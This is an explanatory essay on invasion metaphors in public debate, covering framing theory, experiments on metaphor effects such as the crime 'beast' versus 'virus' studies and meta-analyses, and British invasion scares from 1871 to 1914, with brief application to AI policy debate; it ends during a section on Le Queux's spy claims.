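# Invasion language in public debate and in news coverage of AI risk

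## What an invasion frame is and how framing effects are measured

An invasion frame describes a problem as the arrival of a hostile outsider. Politicians and journalists have long described immigrants, diseases, plants and foreign powers this way, and some recent warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) use similar language. Linguists, psychologists and communication scholars study invasion frames as part of their research on framing, or how the choice of what to mention and which words to use affects what an audience believes and wants done. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in which people read slightly different versions of the same text.

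Here is an invented item from a local newspaper:

> The town of Milford recorded an increase in foreign workers last year. About 1,200 people moved in, most of them to work at two food-packing plants. The schools enrolled 140 new pupils, and the average rent rose by 6%.

And here it is again with a different noun:

> The town of Milford recorded an invasion of foreign workers last year. About 1,200 people moved in, most of them to work at two food-packing plants. The schools enrolled 140 new pupils, and the average rent rose by 6%.

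Both versions give the same figures. The "increase" version leaves open whether the arrivals are good for Milford, and a reader might think of the plants that needed staff, the landlords who gained or the tenants who lost. The "invasion" version leaves little room for most of those thoughts because it presents 1,200 people who made separate decisions as a single force targeting the town. The second sentence still mentions the packing plants, but they no longer look like the cause, because people don't think of invaders as invited by employers. The word also implies that the town should repel the arrivals, whereas "increase" suggests a change to manage. *Linguistic Metaphors Shape Attitudes towards Immigration* reports almost the same comparison with real readers, in which changing one word was enough to shift attitudes.

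### Frames and metaphors

In *Framing* (1993), the political communication scholar Robert Entman gave a definition that researchers still quote. By his definition, a writer frames an issue by picking out certain parts of it and giving them more salience, which means making them easier to notice and remember and more meaningful to the audience. Framing can promote a definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. A text need not do all four, and a single sentence can do several. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned the rebellion as atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

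Selecting some facts also means leaving others out. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as "200 people will be saved", 72% chose it, compared with 22% when it was described as "400 people will die". Both wordings describe the same outcome, but each mentions only the survivors or only the deaths.

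A metaphor can do some of this framing in one word. In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people reason with metaphors as well as talk in them, understanding one thing, usually abstract, in terms of another that they know better. People "digest" information and complain of "warmed-over" theories because they think of ideas partly as food. On this account, people also draw conclusions about one thing from what they know about the other. Someone who thinks of a recession as a storm may conclude that nobody could have prevented it, while someone who thinks of it as an illness may expect the government to find a cure. Readers already know that an invasion involves an enemy, a border and a defence, and they use that knowledge to fill in the story about foreign workers.

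Researchers disagree about how far everyday metaphors reflect the way people represent things in their minds. Thibodeau, Matlock and Flusberg (2019) critically assess the claim that they do in *The role of metaphor in communication and thought*. A person can speak of a "wave" of immigration without thinking of water. This doubt matters less for the study of public debate, because an experimenter can test whether a word changes people's answers without settling how they think.

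### The five features of an invasion frame

An invasion frame has up to five features: an outsider, a boundary the outsider crosses, a hostile purpose, a threatened "we", and a remedy of keeping out or fighting back. These features supply the content of Entman's four framing functions for one kind of story. Each presents as settled a claim that a policymaker would otherwise have to argue for.

An invasion frame attributes a problem to outsiders. Milford's rents, for example, could have risen both because foreigners came and because the town built no housing for ten years. An invasion frame includes only the first cause, so the natural target of policy becomes foreigners rather than the planning office.

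An invasion frame includes a boundary, such as a national border, a coastline, a quarantine line or the edge of a native habitat. The frame makes that boundary the obvious place to act and how much crosses it the obvious measure of success or failure. Policies that operate elsewhere, such as wage inspections inside packing plants, start to seem irrelevant.

Hostile purpose is the feature that most clearly separates an invasion from a large arrival. The linguistic study *Animals vs. Armies* says that military wording for immigration evokes an aggressive incursion by a foreign enemy force. The Contrarian's essay *How metaphors catalyze and crystallize anti-immigrant sentiment and policy* (2025) adds that the word "invasion" casts people seeking refuge or opportunity as enemy combatants, which makes a response by force look legitimate. Purpose matters for policy because people will bargain with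 a neighbour who harms them by accident but usually not with an attacker. It is also the feature most likely to be false or meaningless, since an invasive plant has no intentions and whether an AI system can have them is disputed.

The threatened "we" determines whose losses count. The Milford item presents the whole town as the victim, although the plant owners gained and some shopkeepers presumably did too. A strong "we" makes it awkward for these people to speak up, since they would seem to be siding with the enemy.

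The way a problem is described also suggests a remedy. In *Generative metaphor*, the planning theorist Donald Schön (1993) describes how the same run-down district can be seen as a disease that must be cured or as a natural community that must be protected and restored. Planners who see blight will want to cut it out, and planners who see a community will want to support it. Neither group needs to argue much for its plan, because the description they chose already implies it. The University of Michigan's *Tweeted metaphors shape views about immigration*, a summary of research on social media posts, likewise reports that each metaphor for immigrants has its own logic of threats and plausible remedies. Someone who accepts "invasion" has therefore accepted most of the case for exclusion before anyone has asked what exclusion costs or whether it would work.

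Since a text need not perform all of Entman's functions, it need not contain every feature of an invasion frame either. "Rapid immigration is straining our schools" contains an outsider, a boundary and a "we", but no hostile purpose or stated remedy. It is much weaker than an invasion frame, though a worried reader might react to both in the same way.

### How a framing experiment works

Finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone. Entman notes that salience depends on the reader's existing ideas as well as on the words. Researchers therefore run experiments to test whether a frame has an effect.

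The experimenter writes two versions of a text that differ only in the wording under study. One contains the metaphor ("invasion"), and the other, the literal control, puts the same content plainly ("increase"). A computer randomly assigns each participant to a version. With enough people, the two groups will have about the same mix of ages, parties and prior opinions, so a difference in their answers afterwards must come from the wording or from chance. If readers chose their own version, as they choose their own newspapers, people already hostile to immigration might pick the "invasion" text, and the experimenter couldn't tell whether the wording had affected their answers.

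After reading, all participants answer the same questions. It helps to distinguish three kinds, because a text can change answers to one kind without changing answers to the others. Belief questions are about how things are ("Will the new workers lower local wages?"). Attitude questions ask for approval or disapproval ("Do you favour stricter limits?"). Intention questions ask what the participant plans to do ("Would you sign a petition for stricter limits?").

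Actual behaviour is much harder to study, and intentions are a poor substitute because people do not always act on them. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment on the eve of the 2008 American presidential election. Some registered voters in California answered a survey about being "a voter", and others answered one about whether "to vote". Voting records later showed turnout of 95.5% in the "voter" group and 81.8% in the other. Other researchers later tried to reproduce the result and failed. The reviewers think that reports of very subtle wording dramatically changing behaviour are especially hard to replicate, and that seems a sensible default assumption for invasion language too.

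Some studies compare two metaphors without a literal control. In one that Flusberg and colleagues describe, people who read about a cancer patient's "battle" agreed more with fatalistic statements about the disease than people who read about a "journey". Without a literal version, this comparison cannot show whether "battle" raised fatalism or "journey" lowered it.

A framing effect is a change in belief or opinion caused by how an issue is described while the facts stay the same, as they do in the Milford item. But two descriptions of the same facts may still give readers different information, because readers also draw conclusions from a reporter's choice of words. If a newspaper prints "invasion", a reasonable person may suppose that the reporter saw something to justify it. Flusberg and colleagues likewise see framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that communicate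 different information. So a framing effect does not prove that readers are gullible, and may show only that they trusted the writer.

### What an effect size means

Experimenters use different scales, so they need a common unit in which to compare results. The usual one is the effect size *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread:

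*d* = (average of metaphor group − average of literal group) / standard deviation

Suppose readers of the Milford item rate their support for stricter limits on foreign workers from 0 to 100. The "increase" group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 25, so that roughly two thirds of people fall between 25 and 75. An effect of *d* = 0.1 then means that the "invasion" group averages 52.5. An effect of 0.5 means that it averages 62.5. If answers follow a bell curve, the numbers work out like this:

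| Effect size (*d*) | Average in the "invasion" group | Share of that group above the "increase" group's average | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% | – |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 54% | about 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 58% | about 390 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 69% | about 64 |

By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The last column gives the number of readers an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual threshold of statistical significance. With 50 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference between the averages by about 5 points, twice the size of a true effect of 0.1. A small study will usually miss such an effect, and will exaggerate it when it does detect it. Researchers therefore pool many experiments. *Real, but Limited*, by Amsalem and Zoizner, pools 138 experiments on framing in politics. For metaphors in political messages,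 one pooled estimate that Flusberg and colleagues cite is about 0.1.

In the worked example, an effect of 0.1 moves four people in a hundred across the midpoint, which could decide a close vote but not a lopsided one. Most experiments measure opinion shortly after a single reading, whereas in daily life people encounter a frame many times, along with opposing frames. Nobody has systematically measured how long different framing effects last. Flusberg and colleagues report that some studies found the effects faded quickly and others found they persisted for several weeks.

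### Three policy outcomes

Even a large effect on worry would not show which policy a reader wants. For AI, there are three broad options. Restriction means banning, pausing or excluding the technology. Responsible development means letting development continue under conditions such as testing, disclosure, standards or liability. Acceleration means speeding it up, for example through subsidies or the removal of rules. The rough equivalents for immigration are closing the border, admitting people under permits and quotas, and recruiting more workers from abroad.

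People who are convinced that advanced AI could do terrible harm could all give the same answer to "How worried are you?" and still favour different policies, because they disagree about the cause. Someone who thinks the harm comes from building such systems at all will favour a ban, while someone who blames careless development will favour testing and liability. Someone who most fears that a hostile government will get there first may want to build faster. An invasion frame attributes the harm to whoever is cast as the outsider. If the outsider is the machine, keeping it out means restricting AI, but if it is a rival country, AI becomes a weapon for defence.

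Entman describes how, before the 1991 war against Iraq, American political leaders and the press largely agreed on the problem, its cause and who was in the wrong. They still disagreed over whether to go to war at once or to impose sanctions first, with war likely later. The shared frame did narrow the options under debate, since negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait received little news coverage.

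Alarm can also fail to produce any demand for policy. War metaphors raise people's sense of urgency, but Flusberg and colleagues warn that emotional appeals can make people feel helpless and withdraw. They advise anyone who uses such language in a health emergency to follow it with a hopeful message about how to address the problem. Because a rise in concern is compatible with support for any policy or for none, an experiment on alarming messages has to ask about each policy separately.

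### From frame to opinion, and from opinion to policy

People who say that invasion language "led to" a law often confuse whether the frame changed opinion with whether opinion changed policy. Experiments like those above can answer the first question, at least for the people and texts they tested. They are almost no help with the second, which requires historical evidence about what ministers had already planned before the scare, who lobbied, and which proposals failed although the public was frightened.

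A frame may not change opinion or, through it, policy. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment that tested frames during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration, where voters decided the policy directly. Whichever side a frame favored, it reinforced voters' existing partisan attachments instead of winning them over. Framing effects found in the laboratory may disappear in a debate where everyone has already heard the arguments.

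Influence can also run the other way, from leaders to the public. In Entman's account of the Iraq debate, views outside the accepted frame went unreported and gained few adherents, so leaders felt no pressure to consider them. In such a case, apparent public support for a policy is partly a product of the policy itself. Polls don't solve this problem, because poll questions also frame the issue. Entman cites survey research from the AIDS epidemic that a legislator could have used to claim public support for either of two positions. A majority supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

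## Crime as a beast or a virus: how much a metaphor changes opinion

In the best-known test of whether a metaphor can change a policy opinion, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave 485 American students a paragraph about rising crime in an imaginary city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same figures, such as a rise in murders from 330 in 2004 to over 500 in 2007. The students then wrote, in their own words, what Addison should do.

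The two psychologists had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real virus or wild beast. People who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source, stop it spreading and teach residents better hygiene. People who imagined the beast wanted to hunt it down and cage or kill it. If readers think about crime through the metaphor, those who read the virus version should want to look for causes, and those who read the beast version should favor policing.

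The students' answers fitted that prediction. Of those who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police, more jails or harsher sentences. Of those who read about a virus, 56% did, and the others proposed reforms such as better schools or less poverty. The gap corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of about 0.45, close to medium. Only 15 students (3%) underlined the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most. Most chose the crime statistics, which were the same for everyone.

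In a second experiment the two versions differed by a single word ("Crime is a beast ravaging the city of Addison", or "a virus"), and the gap was almost as wide, at 71% against 54%. The gap vanished in a variation where participants named a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word. The metaphor also made no difference when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor guides how people read everything after it. The Addison text mentions "vulnerabilities" and weakened "defense systems", which could describe a sick body or a town under attack. If this explanation is right, "invasion" should affect readers much more in a headline than in a closing quotation.

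Answers to an open question may show only which idea comes to mind first, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave 939 people a list of policies to choose from. The gap was smaller than with open questions, but 42% of beast readers still preferred an enforcement policy, against 31% of virus readers. Only about half of the participants asked to recall the metaphor could do so, and those who had forgotten it were as likely to choose a policy that matched it as those who remembered. The effect depended on political party, with Democrats and Independents 12 or 13 points more likely to choose enforcement after reading "beast" than after reading "virus", and Republicans 3 points less likely. The psychologists think this is most likely because Republicans already had firm opinions on crime.

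Like the study of a cancer patient's "battle" and "journey", all these experiments compared two metaphors without a literal control, so the difference in opinion might come from "beast", "virus" or both.

### Adding a plain version

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments that added a third version of the report, beginning "Crime is a problem". They suspected that other wording in the Addison text was strengthening the metaphor's effect, so they also wrote a version without that wording. Where the original said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", the new version said that the city's measures to maintain security had been less successful. In two of the experiments, participants gave their policy preferences both before and after reading.

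The first experiment was conducted in Dutch in the Netherlands and replaced Addison with the real town of Almere. The other three used American participants and kept Addison. In all four, participants ranked five policies, three of which counted as enforcement. Each participant's score, from 0 to 2, was the number of enforcement policies in their top two.

None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the fourth and largest, with 1,026 participants, the average score was 1.10 for "problem", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.05 for "beast". Readers of the "beast" version were expected to favour enforcement most, but they favoured it slightly less than the others. The extra metaphors in the original text also made no difference. The first three experiments had only about 250 participants each, which gave them a 95% chance of detecting a medium effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting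 a small one. The fourth had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, but not one of 0.1.

Reading about crime did shift people's opinions, whichever word the report used. In the Dutch experiment the average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, and in the first American one it rose from 0.75 to 1.15, shifts of roughly 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. A newspaper that runs many stories about a danger may therefore harden its readers' views even if it words each story plainly. Steen and colleagues urge caution, however, because the report describes a sudden outbreak of crime, which may call for police more than a long-term problem would, and because the list of policies leaned towards enforcement.

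### The reply

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one of the five policies, "Develop neighborhood watch programs and do more community outreach". Both teams had counted it as enforcement because, in 2011, 35 people had placed it at 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement). In 2014 the psychologists asked 242 people and got an average of 37. Opinion about neighbourhood watches seemed to have changed, and the policy now belonged with reform.

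They then combined the data from the largest of the 2014 experiments with data from a new experiment, for a total of 876 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, "virus" seemed to make people *more* likely to choose enforcement, the reverse of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, the original finding reappeared, with 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor choosing enforcement, against 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

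This reanalysis is not very convincing. The direction of the result depends on how one ambiguous policy is classified, and that policy was reclassified after Steen and colleagues had reported no effect. Chance alone would produce a raw gap of 4.4 points or more between groups of this size about one time in six. The gap reached statistical significance only in a model that also included age, sex and politics, which an algorithm had selected from a longer list of variables.

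A further experiment is better evidence because it left out the ambiguous policy. The psychologists asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and reformed schools. Among people who read the beast metaphor, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The effect size (*d*) was between 0.15 and 0.2, less than half that of 2011. In 2011, the gap between the two metaphors was about twice as wide as the gap between Republicans and everyone else. In the new experiment, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as wide as the one between the metaphors.

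The psychologists also objected to the literal control. They had 248 people rate from 0 to 100 how severe each opening sentence made crime seem. "Beast" scored 80, "virus" 78 and "problem" 58. "Horrific problem" scored 81, though people found it much more ordinary than either metaphor. The psychologists argue that no wording is neutral, so comparing a metaphor with "problem" cannot isolate the metaphor's effect.

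That objection is fair as a point about theories of metaphor, but it matters less for public debate. An editor who decides against "invasion" will write "increase" or "arrivals", and if those words sound milder, the editor is choosing that mildness too. The objection also doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference in readers' policy preferences. If "beast" makes crime sound much worse than "problem" does, a difference should have been easier to find.

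### Ninety-one experiments together

The dispute over experiments about one fictional city cannot settle how much metaphors matter in general. A meta-analysis pools many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A 2019 meta-analysis of metaphors in political messages combined 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants. Each experiment compared a metaphorical text with a non-metaphorical one.

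That requirement excluded the 2011 Addison study because it had no plain version, and it admitted the four experiments by Steen and colleagues that did not find the same effect.

Across all 91 experiments the average effect was *d* = 0.11. The researchers separated two ways of using a metaphor. In 55 experiments only some words changed, as when a report on the euro crisis said a country was "under fire" instead of putting it literally. In the other 36, a metaphorical idea organised the whole text, with or without metaphorical words. For example, news stories that treat an election as a military campaign dwell on each candidate's tactics for winning. The effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for ideas that organised the whole text.

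The researchers also sorted the outcomes by the kind of question people had answered:

| Outcome | All metaphorical frames | Words only | Whole concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Attitudes, including policy preferences | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Intentions | no reliable effect | no reliable effect | no reliable effect |

An effect of 0.04 is tiny, equal to one point on the 100-point scale for the Milford item. An experimenter would need almost 10,000 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Steen and colleagues had about 350, so their failure to find an effect is what one would expect from this average.

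The larger figure for whole concepts reflects differences in content as well as metaphor, since a story about candidates' tactics contains different material from one about their policies. It is still the better guide to a full invasion frame, because a story with an outsider, a breached border, a hostile purpose, a threatened "we" and a call to fight back is much more like the texts behind that figure than like a report in which one noun has changed. The subject may matter too, as concept frames had about half as much effect on science and education topics (0.11) as on others (0.23).

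These averages could still be too high, because journals prefer studies that find something. To reduce this publication bias, the researchers included 23 experiments from dissertations, conference papers and a book. They also ran several tests:

- **Do smaller experiments report larger effects?** They should if journals reject null results, since small experiments exaggerate the effects they detect. Two tests found this pattern.
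- **How many experiments seem to be missing?** If results scatter evenly around the true effect, a gap on the low side suggests unpublished failures. This method found only one missing experiment, and filling it in left the average at 0.11.
- **Does the place of publication matter?** Journal articles had an average effect of 0.13, and other sources 0.05. The difference fell just short of statistical significance.
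- **Do the significant results look forced?** Researchers who keep adjusting an analysis until it works tend to end up just under the significance threshold. The results here clustered well below it, which suggests that most were honest.

Overall, metaphors probably do have some effect, but the true average is likely to be a little lower than 0.11.

The average also hides differences between the experiments. Chance would explain only about a third of the variation in their results. Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022), in *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, note that some metaphors persuade, some have no effect and some make a text less persuasive than its literal version. They think it is more useful to ask when, how and for whom a metaphor works.

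In one set of experiments, Americans read an opinion piece urging the United Nations to intervene in a conflict between two invented countries. The piece might describe a region as "involved" in war (literal), "trapped" in it (a familiar metaphor) or "entangled" in it (a less familiar one). In the longer of two versions, the less familiar metaphors made readers rate the piece as better written and more believable, and readers who rated it highly viewed the policy more favorably. In the shorter version, the metaphors influenced support through how novel and enjoyable readers found the piece. So a metaphor may sometimes win support because it improves the writing, without anyone reasoning from it.

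### When people hear the other side

The meta-analysis of political framing by Amsalem and Zoizner covers more than metaphor. It includes experiments in which, for example, one text stresses a policy's cost and another its fairness. The two researchers found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, well above metaphor's effect of about 0.1 on attitudes. That makes sense, because a text that raises a new consideration gives readers more to respond to than a text that rewords an old one.

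But the effects were small in experiments that showed people competing frames, as a real campaign would. A resident of Milford who reads about an "invasion" of foreign workers may also hear a plant manager explain that the town cannot fill its jobs, and each account makes the other less persuasive. Framing had negligible effects on behaviour. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians can influence citizens by framing issues, but only within limits, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars suppose.

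One-sided coverage therefore matters especially in invasion scares. If every newspaper in a country uses the same frame, readers are in roughly the position of participants who saw a single text, and the medium-sized estimate may apply. If half the press ridicules the scare, the small estimate is the better guess.

### Why discourse analysts see more power in metaphor

Critical discourse analysts closely read speeches, news and other texts for what the language implies about power and policy. Some of them think these experiments miss most of what metaphors do. Across the 109 studies reviewed in *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), discourse analysts typically reported strong effects in the direction the metaphor suggests, while experimenters found weaker and less consistent effects.

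According to the review, one reason is that the two groups study different metaphors. Discourse analysts tend to choose real examples that are more negative and extreme, while experimenters more often write milder, fictional ones. The methods themselves may also produce different answers.

The analysts' best argument is that an experiment tests a single reading, while a citizen may hear a metaphor for years, in its harshest form, from leaders they trust and about people who live nearby. The control group has heard it too. Someone who has heard about an immigrant "invasion" for a decade does not forget it on reading the word "increase", so the difference between the two groups does not include the effect of that earlier exposure. Metaphors may matter most through their influence on the ministers and officials who write policy, whom experimenters rarely recruit. Thibodeau and Boroditsky make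 a milder version of this argument in their reply, saying that metaphors outside the laboratory can be extended, repeated and amplified, and so may shift opinion further.

The experimenters' best argument is that a text alone can't show what effect it had. Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s, American law then imposed longer sentences for drug crimes, and the incarceration rate more than quadrupled. The war metaphor may have persuaded voters to accept harsh sentences, or the government may have already wanted them and picked a metaphor to match. The speeches would look the same in either case. An analyst who picks out the most striking metaphors, or those that came before a dramatic policy, will also find it easy to believe that the metaphors caused what followed.

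Both arguments are sound. Exposure is a good reason to treat 0.04 as too low an estimate for a word that people hear every day. But it doesn't show what the right estimate is, and people hear the opposing frames repeatedly too.

### What to expect from an invasion frame

The pooled results suggest that an invasion frame would change people's beliefs about a threat more than their policy preferences, and their policy preferences more than their behavior.

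"Invasion" comes close to stating that the arrivals are dangerous, so someone who accepts the word has nearly answered the question "Are they a threat?" To answer "Should the government let fewer in?", the same person also has to consider the packing plants, the cost of enforcement, fairness and perhaps what their party thinks. Going by the average effects, metaphorical words would raise belief in a threat by about 7 points on the Milford scale and support for stricter limits by less than 1. A whole story built on the idea of an invasion might add about 8 points to belief and 5 to support. The gap between belief and preference is clear for single words, but for whole concepts it is small enough that it could be due to chance.

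The second step, from preferences to action, has less support. The 2019 researchers found no reliable effect on intentions, but only 10 of their experiments measured them. The estimate from those 10 was 0.10, the same as for attitudes, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 0.27. That range is too wide to show that intentions move less than opinions do. Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that framing has negligible effects on behaviour is better evidence that action is harder to change. Common sense also suggests this, since signing a petition or joining a march takes time and a person must think that it will help.

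Experiments on immigration wording and on warnings about AI can test this prediction. It would be wrong if a single reading raised support for a ban as much as it raised worry, or if people who read about an invasion became much more willing to act but no more afraid.

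## Invasion scares in Britain, 1871 to 1914

British readers were exposed to invasion language for decades between 1871 and 1914, a kind of exposure that single-reading experiments don't test. Magazines and newspapers printed many stories in which a foreign army landed in England, while the government's own experts repeatedly studied whether one could. In the same years, campaigners began to call the arrival of poor foreigners, most of them Jews from the Russian Empire, an "alien invasion" ("alien" was the legal word for a foreigner). New laws or spending followed both alarms, so historians can compare what people feared with the actual danger and the government's response.

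### The Battle of Dorking

In May 1871, a few months after German armies had beaten France, *Blackwood's Magazine* published *The Battle of Dorking*, a story by George Chesney, an army engineer who at first remained anonymous. In it, an old man tells his grandchildren how, fifty years earlier, a German army landed on the Sussex coast, broke the British line at the town of Dorking and ended the British Empire. Kirkwood (2012), in *The Impact of Fiction on Public Debate in Late Victorian Britain*, reports that the sixpenny pamphlet edition sold over 80,000 copies in June and another 30,000 in July. Translations and parodies appeared within the year. In 1914 a publisher reissued the story (Chesney, 1914) with a preface about its parallels with the readers' own time.

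Chesney said openly that he had written the story as propaganda for better defence. His narrator blames the Germans less than the British, who had let a thinly disguised Liberal government cut the army. Readers who accepted the story would therefore want more spending on defence, and the Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, saw this at once. He told a working men's club in Whitby that such alarmism meant "the spending of more and more of your money".

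That September the army held manoeuvres in the hills near Dorking, with more than 18,000 attackers against just under 10,000 defenders. Kirkwood traces them to the story. But the German victory over France is an equally good explanation for both the story and the manoeuvres, since any army would have wanted to study how the Prussians had won. MPs kept mentioning Dorking for years, and by 1903 the government had built thirteen forts to protect London, three of them overlooking Chesney's imaginary battlefield. Kirkwood finds this striking but accepts that nobody can show that the story led directly to the forts.

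The next scare was over a railway tunnel under the Channel, for which companies began trial borings around 1880. Garnet Wolseley, one of the army's leading generals, warned that an enemy could seize the English end. The government halted the digging in 1882, and a parliamentary committee came out against the tunnel the following year. Ministers could object to the tunnel without believing that France was planning an attack, because it would weaken the one boundary on which Britain relied. Melby's *Public appeals and fiction, c. 1880–1894* discusses the tunnel and a naval scare of 1884 as debates in which campaigners appealed to "the public" as the judge of defence policy, while invasion fiction developed in parallel.

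H. G. Wells extended the genre to invaders from space in *The War of the Worlds*, a serial in 1897 and a book in 1898. His Martians come from a planet whose climate is failing, and they land near Woking in Surrey. Kirkwood points out that Woking lies inside a triangle formed by Dorking, the college that Chesney ran and the ridge where the manoeuvres of 1871 ended. The Martians are outsiders who cross a boundary with a hostile purpose and threaten a "we" that grows from Surrey to the whole human race. The narrator reminds readers that European settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians with as little mercy. Artillery fails to stop the Martians, who die only because they have no resistance to the Earth's bacteria. Chesney's readers could demand a bigger army, but nobody could use Wells's novel to argue for one, because no army in it makes any difference.

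### "The Invasion of 1910"

William Le Queux, a popular novelist, turned the genre into a newspaper campaign. His serial "The Invasion of 1910" ran in the *Daily Mail* from March to July 1906. He prepared it with Lord Roberts, one of Britain's most admired soldiers, who wanted compulsory military service. The newspaper paid for the two men to tour southern and eastern England for four months, looking for the most likely route for a German army. In the story, German agents wreck the railways, the German army besieges London, and people in the ruins regret having ignored Roberts.

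Men dressed as German soldiers paraded through London to advertise Le Queux's serial in the *Daily Mail*, and notices in rival newspapers listed the districts the enemy would attack the next day. Morrison (2025), in *Staging the state of exception*, says that the serial added 80,000 to the *Mail*'s circulation and that the book went through 27 editions. Le Queux claimed sales of a million copies, but Melby (2019), in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914*, finds no source for that figure except Le Queux. Historians often repeat the story that the *Mail*'s owner, Alfred Harmsworth, had the Germans in the serial march through large towns because villages bought too few newspapers. This may be true, but Melby traces it to a 1951 memoir whose writer did not explain how he knew.

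Invasion writers could swap one enemy for another. In 1893 and 1894 Le Queux had written a similar serial for Harmsworth in which France and Russia invaded, and Roberts had endorsed it with the same call for compulsory service. The literary historian Cecil Eby examined sixty invasion stories from 1871 to 1914 and found Germany as the enemy 41 times, France 18 times and Russia 8 times. *Have academic studies of Victorian and Edwardian invasion literature significantly under represented the importance of Russia* (2020) starts from this count. A writer who changes the invader but keeps the remedy probably chose the remedy first. Wood (2014), in *External threats mask internal fears*, also reads the stories of the early 1900s as arguments about domestic questions, including conscription.

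### What the government's inquiries found

Before Le Queux's serial began, the government had already told Parliament that a successful invasion was impossible. According to Hansard (1905), the official record of Parliament, the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, told MPs on 7 March 1905 that the Committee of Imperial Defence, which brought ministers together with the heads of the army and navy, thought it impossible to invade in enough force "to inflict a fatal blow". In an answer a week later, he called conquest an impossibility and said he thought small raids were less important but more complicated (Hansard, 1905). A minister confirmed in Hansard (1908) that the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had taken the view that its ships could stop any force larger than 5,000 to 10,000 men.

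Roberts asked the government to look again. From November 1907 to October 1908, a sub-committee under Herbert Asquith, who became prime minister during the inquiry, heard his case in full. It assumed the conditions most favourable to an invader, with most of the regular army overseas and an attack without warning in peacetime. Asquith explained its conclusions to the Commons (Hansard, 1909). As long as Britain kept its supremacy at sea, landing the 120,000 or 150,000 men that Roberts feared was "an absolutely impracticable operation". If Britain permanently lost that supremacy, even an army like Germany's could not save it. The sub-committee still wanted a home army able to deal with 70,000 invaders, so that any enemy would have to send a force too large to slip past the fleet.

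Roberts was not satisfied, and in November 1908 he asked the House of Lords to call for an army so strong that the most formidable foreign power would hesitate to land (Hansard, *national defence*).

The inquiry's reasoning weakened the case for conscription, but it made any doubt about the navy much more alarming. If Britain's safety depended on having far more battleships than any other country, Germany would threaten it by catching up, and reports that this was happening began to arrive within weeks.

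### The naval scare of 1909

The reports said that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts ahead of its published programme and was already gathering materials for them. Dreadnoughts were a new type of battleship, so powerful that older ones were of little use. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 by the spring of 1912, but now thought it would have 17 and possibly 21, against 18 for Britain (Seligmann 2010, *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*).

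The previous year's budget had paid for only two new dreadnoughts. The Conservative opposition and a large part of the public took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". In the cabinet, David Lloyd George, the finance minister, and Winston Churchill argued for fewer, but the government eventually ordered all eight. The cost was one reason for Lloyd George's tax-raising "People's Budget" of 1909, which led to a constitutional crisis.

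Arms makers stood to gain from the scares. H. H. Mulliner, who managed the Coventry Ordnance Works, warned the government in 1906 that the German firm Krupp was greatly expanding its gun factory. A senior officer noted on the file that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". Seligmann shows that the Admiralty hardly needed Mulliner's warning, because it had known since 1905 that Krupp was growing, and the Admiralty's own attachés regularly toured German yards. One attaché calculated in 1906 that those yards could build nine battleships, three battle cruisers and dozens of smaller ships in two years and nine months.

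Germany never overtook Britain. By the outbreak of war Britain had 45 dreadnoughts built or under construction and Germany had 26, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Lloyd George dismissed the secret evidence as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have followed him in treating the scare as a trick to get money for the navy, but Seligmann argues that the Admiralty had the reports and took them seriously. His evidence that the Admiralty was sincere is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the forecast was sound, because officers can honestly mistake ordering materials early for a plan to finish ships early.

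### Five thousand imaginary spies

Le Queux's *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909) claimed that more than 5,000 German secret agents were working in Britain. To promote the serial version, a weekly newspaper offered readers £10 for accounts of their encounters with spies. Many readers sent letters, and Le Queux passed material to James Edmonds, an intelligence officer at the War Office.

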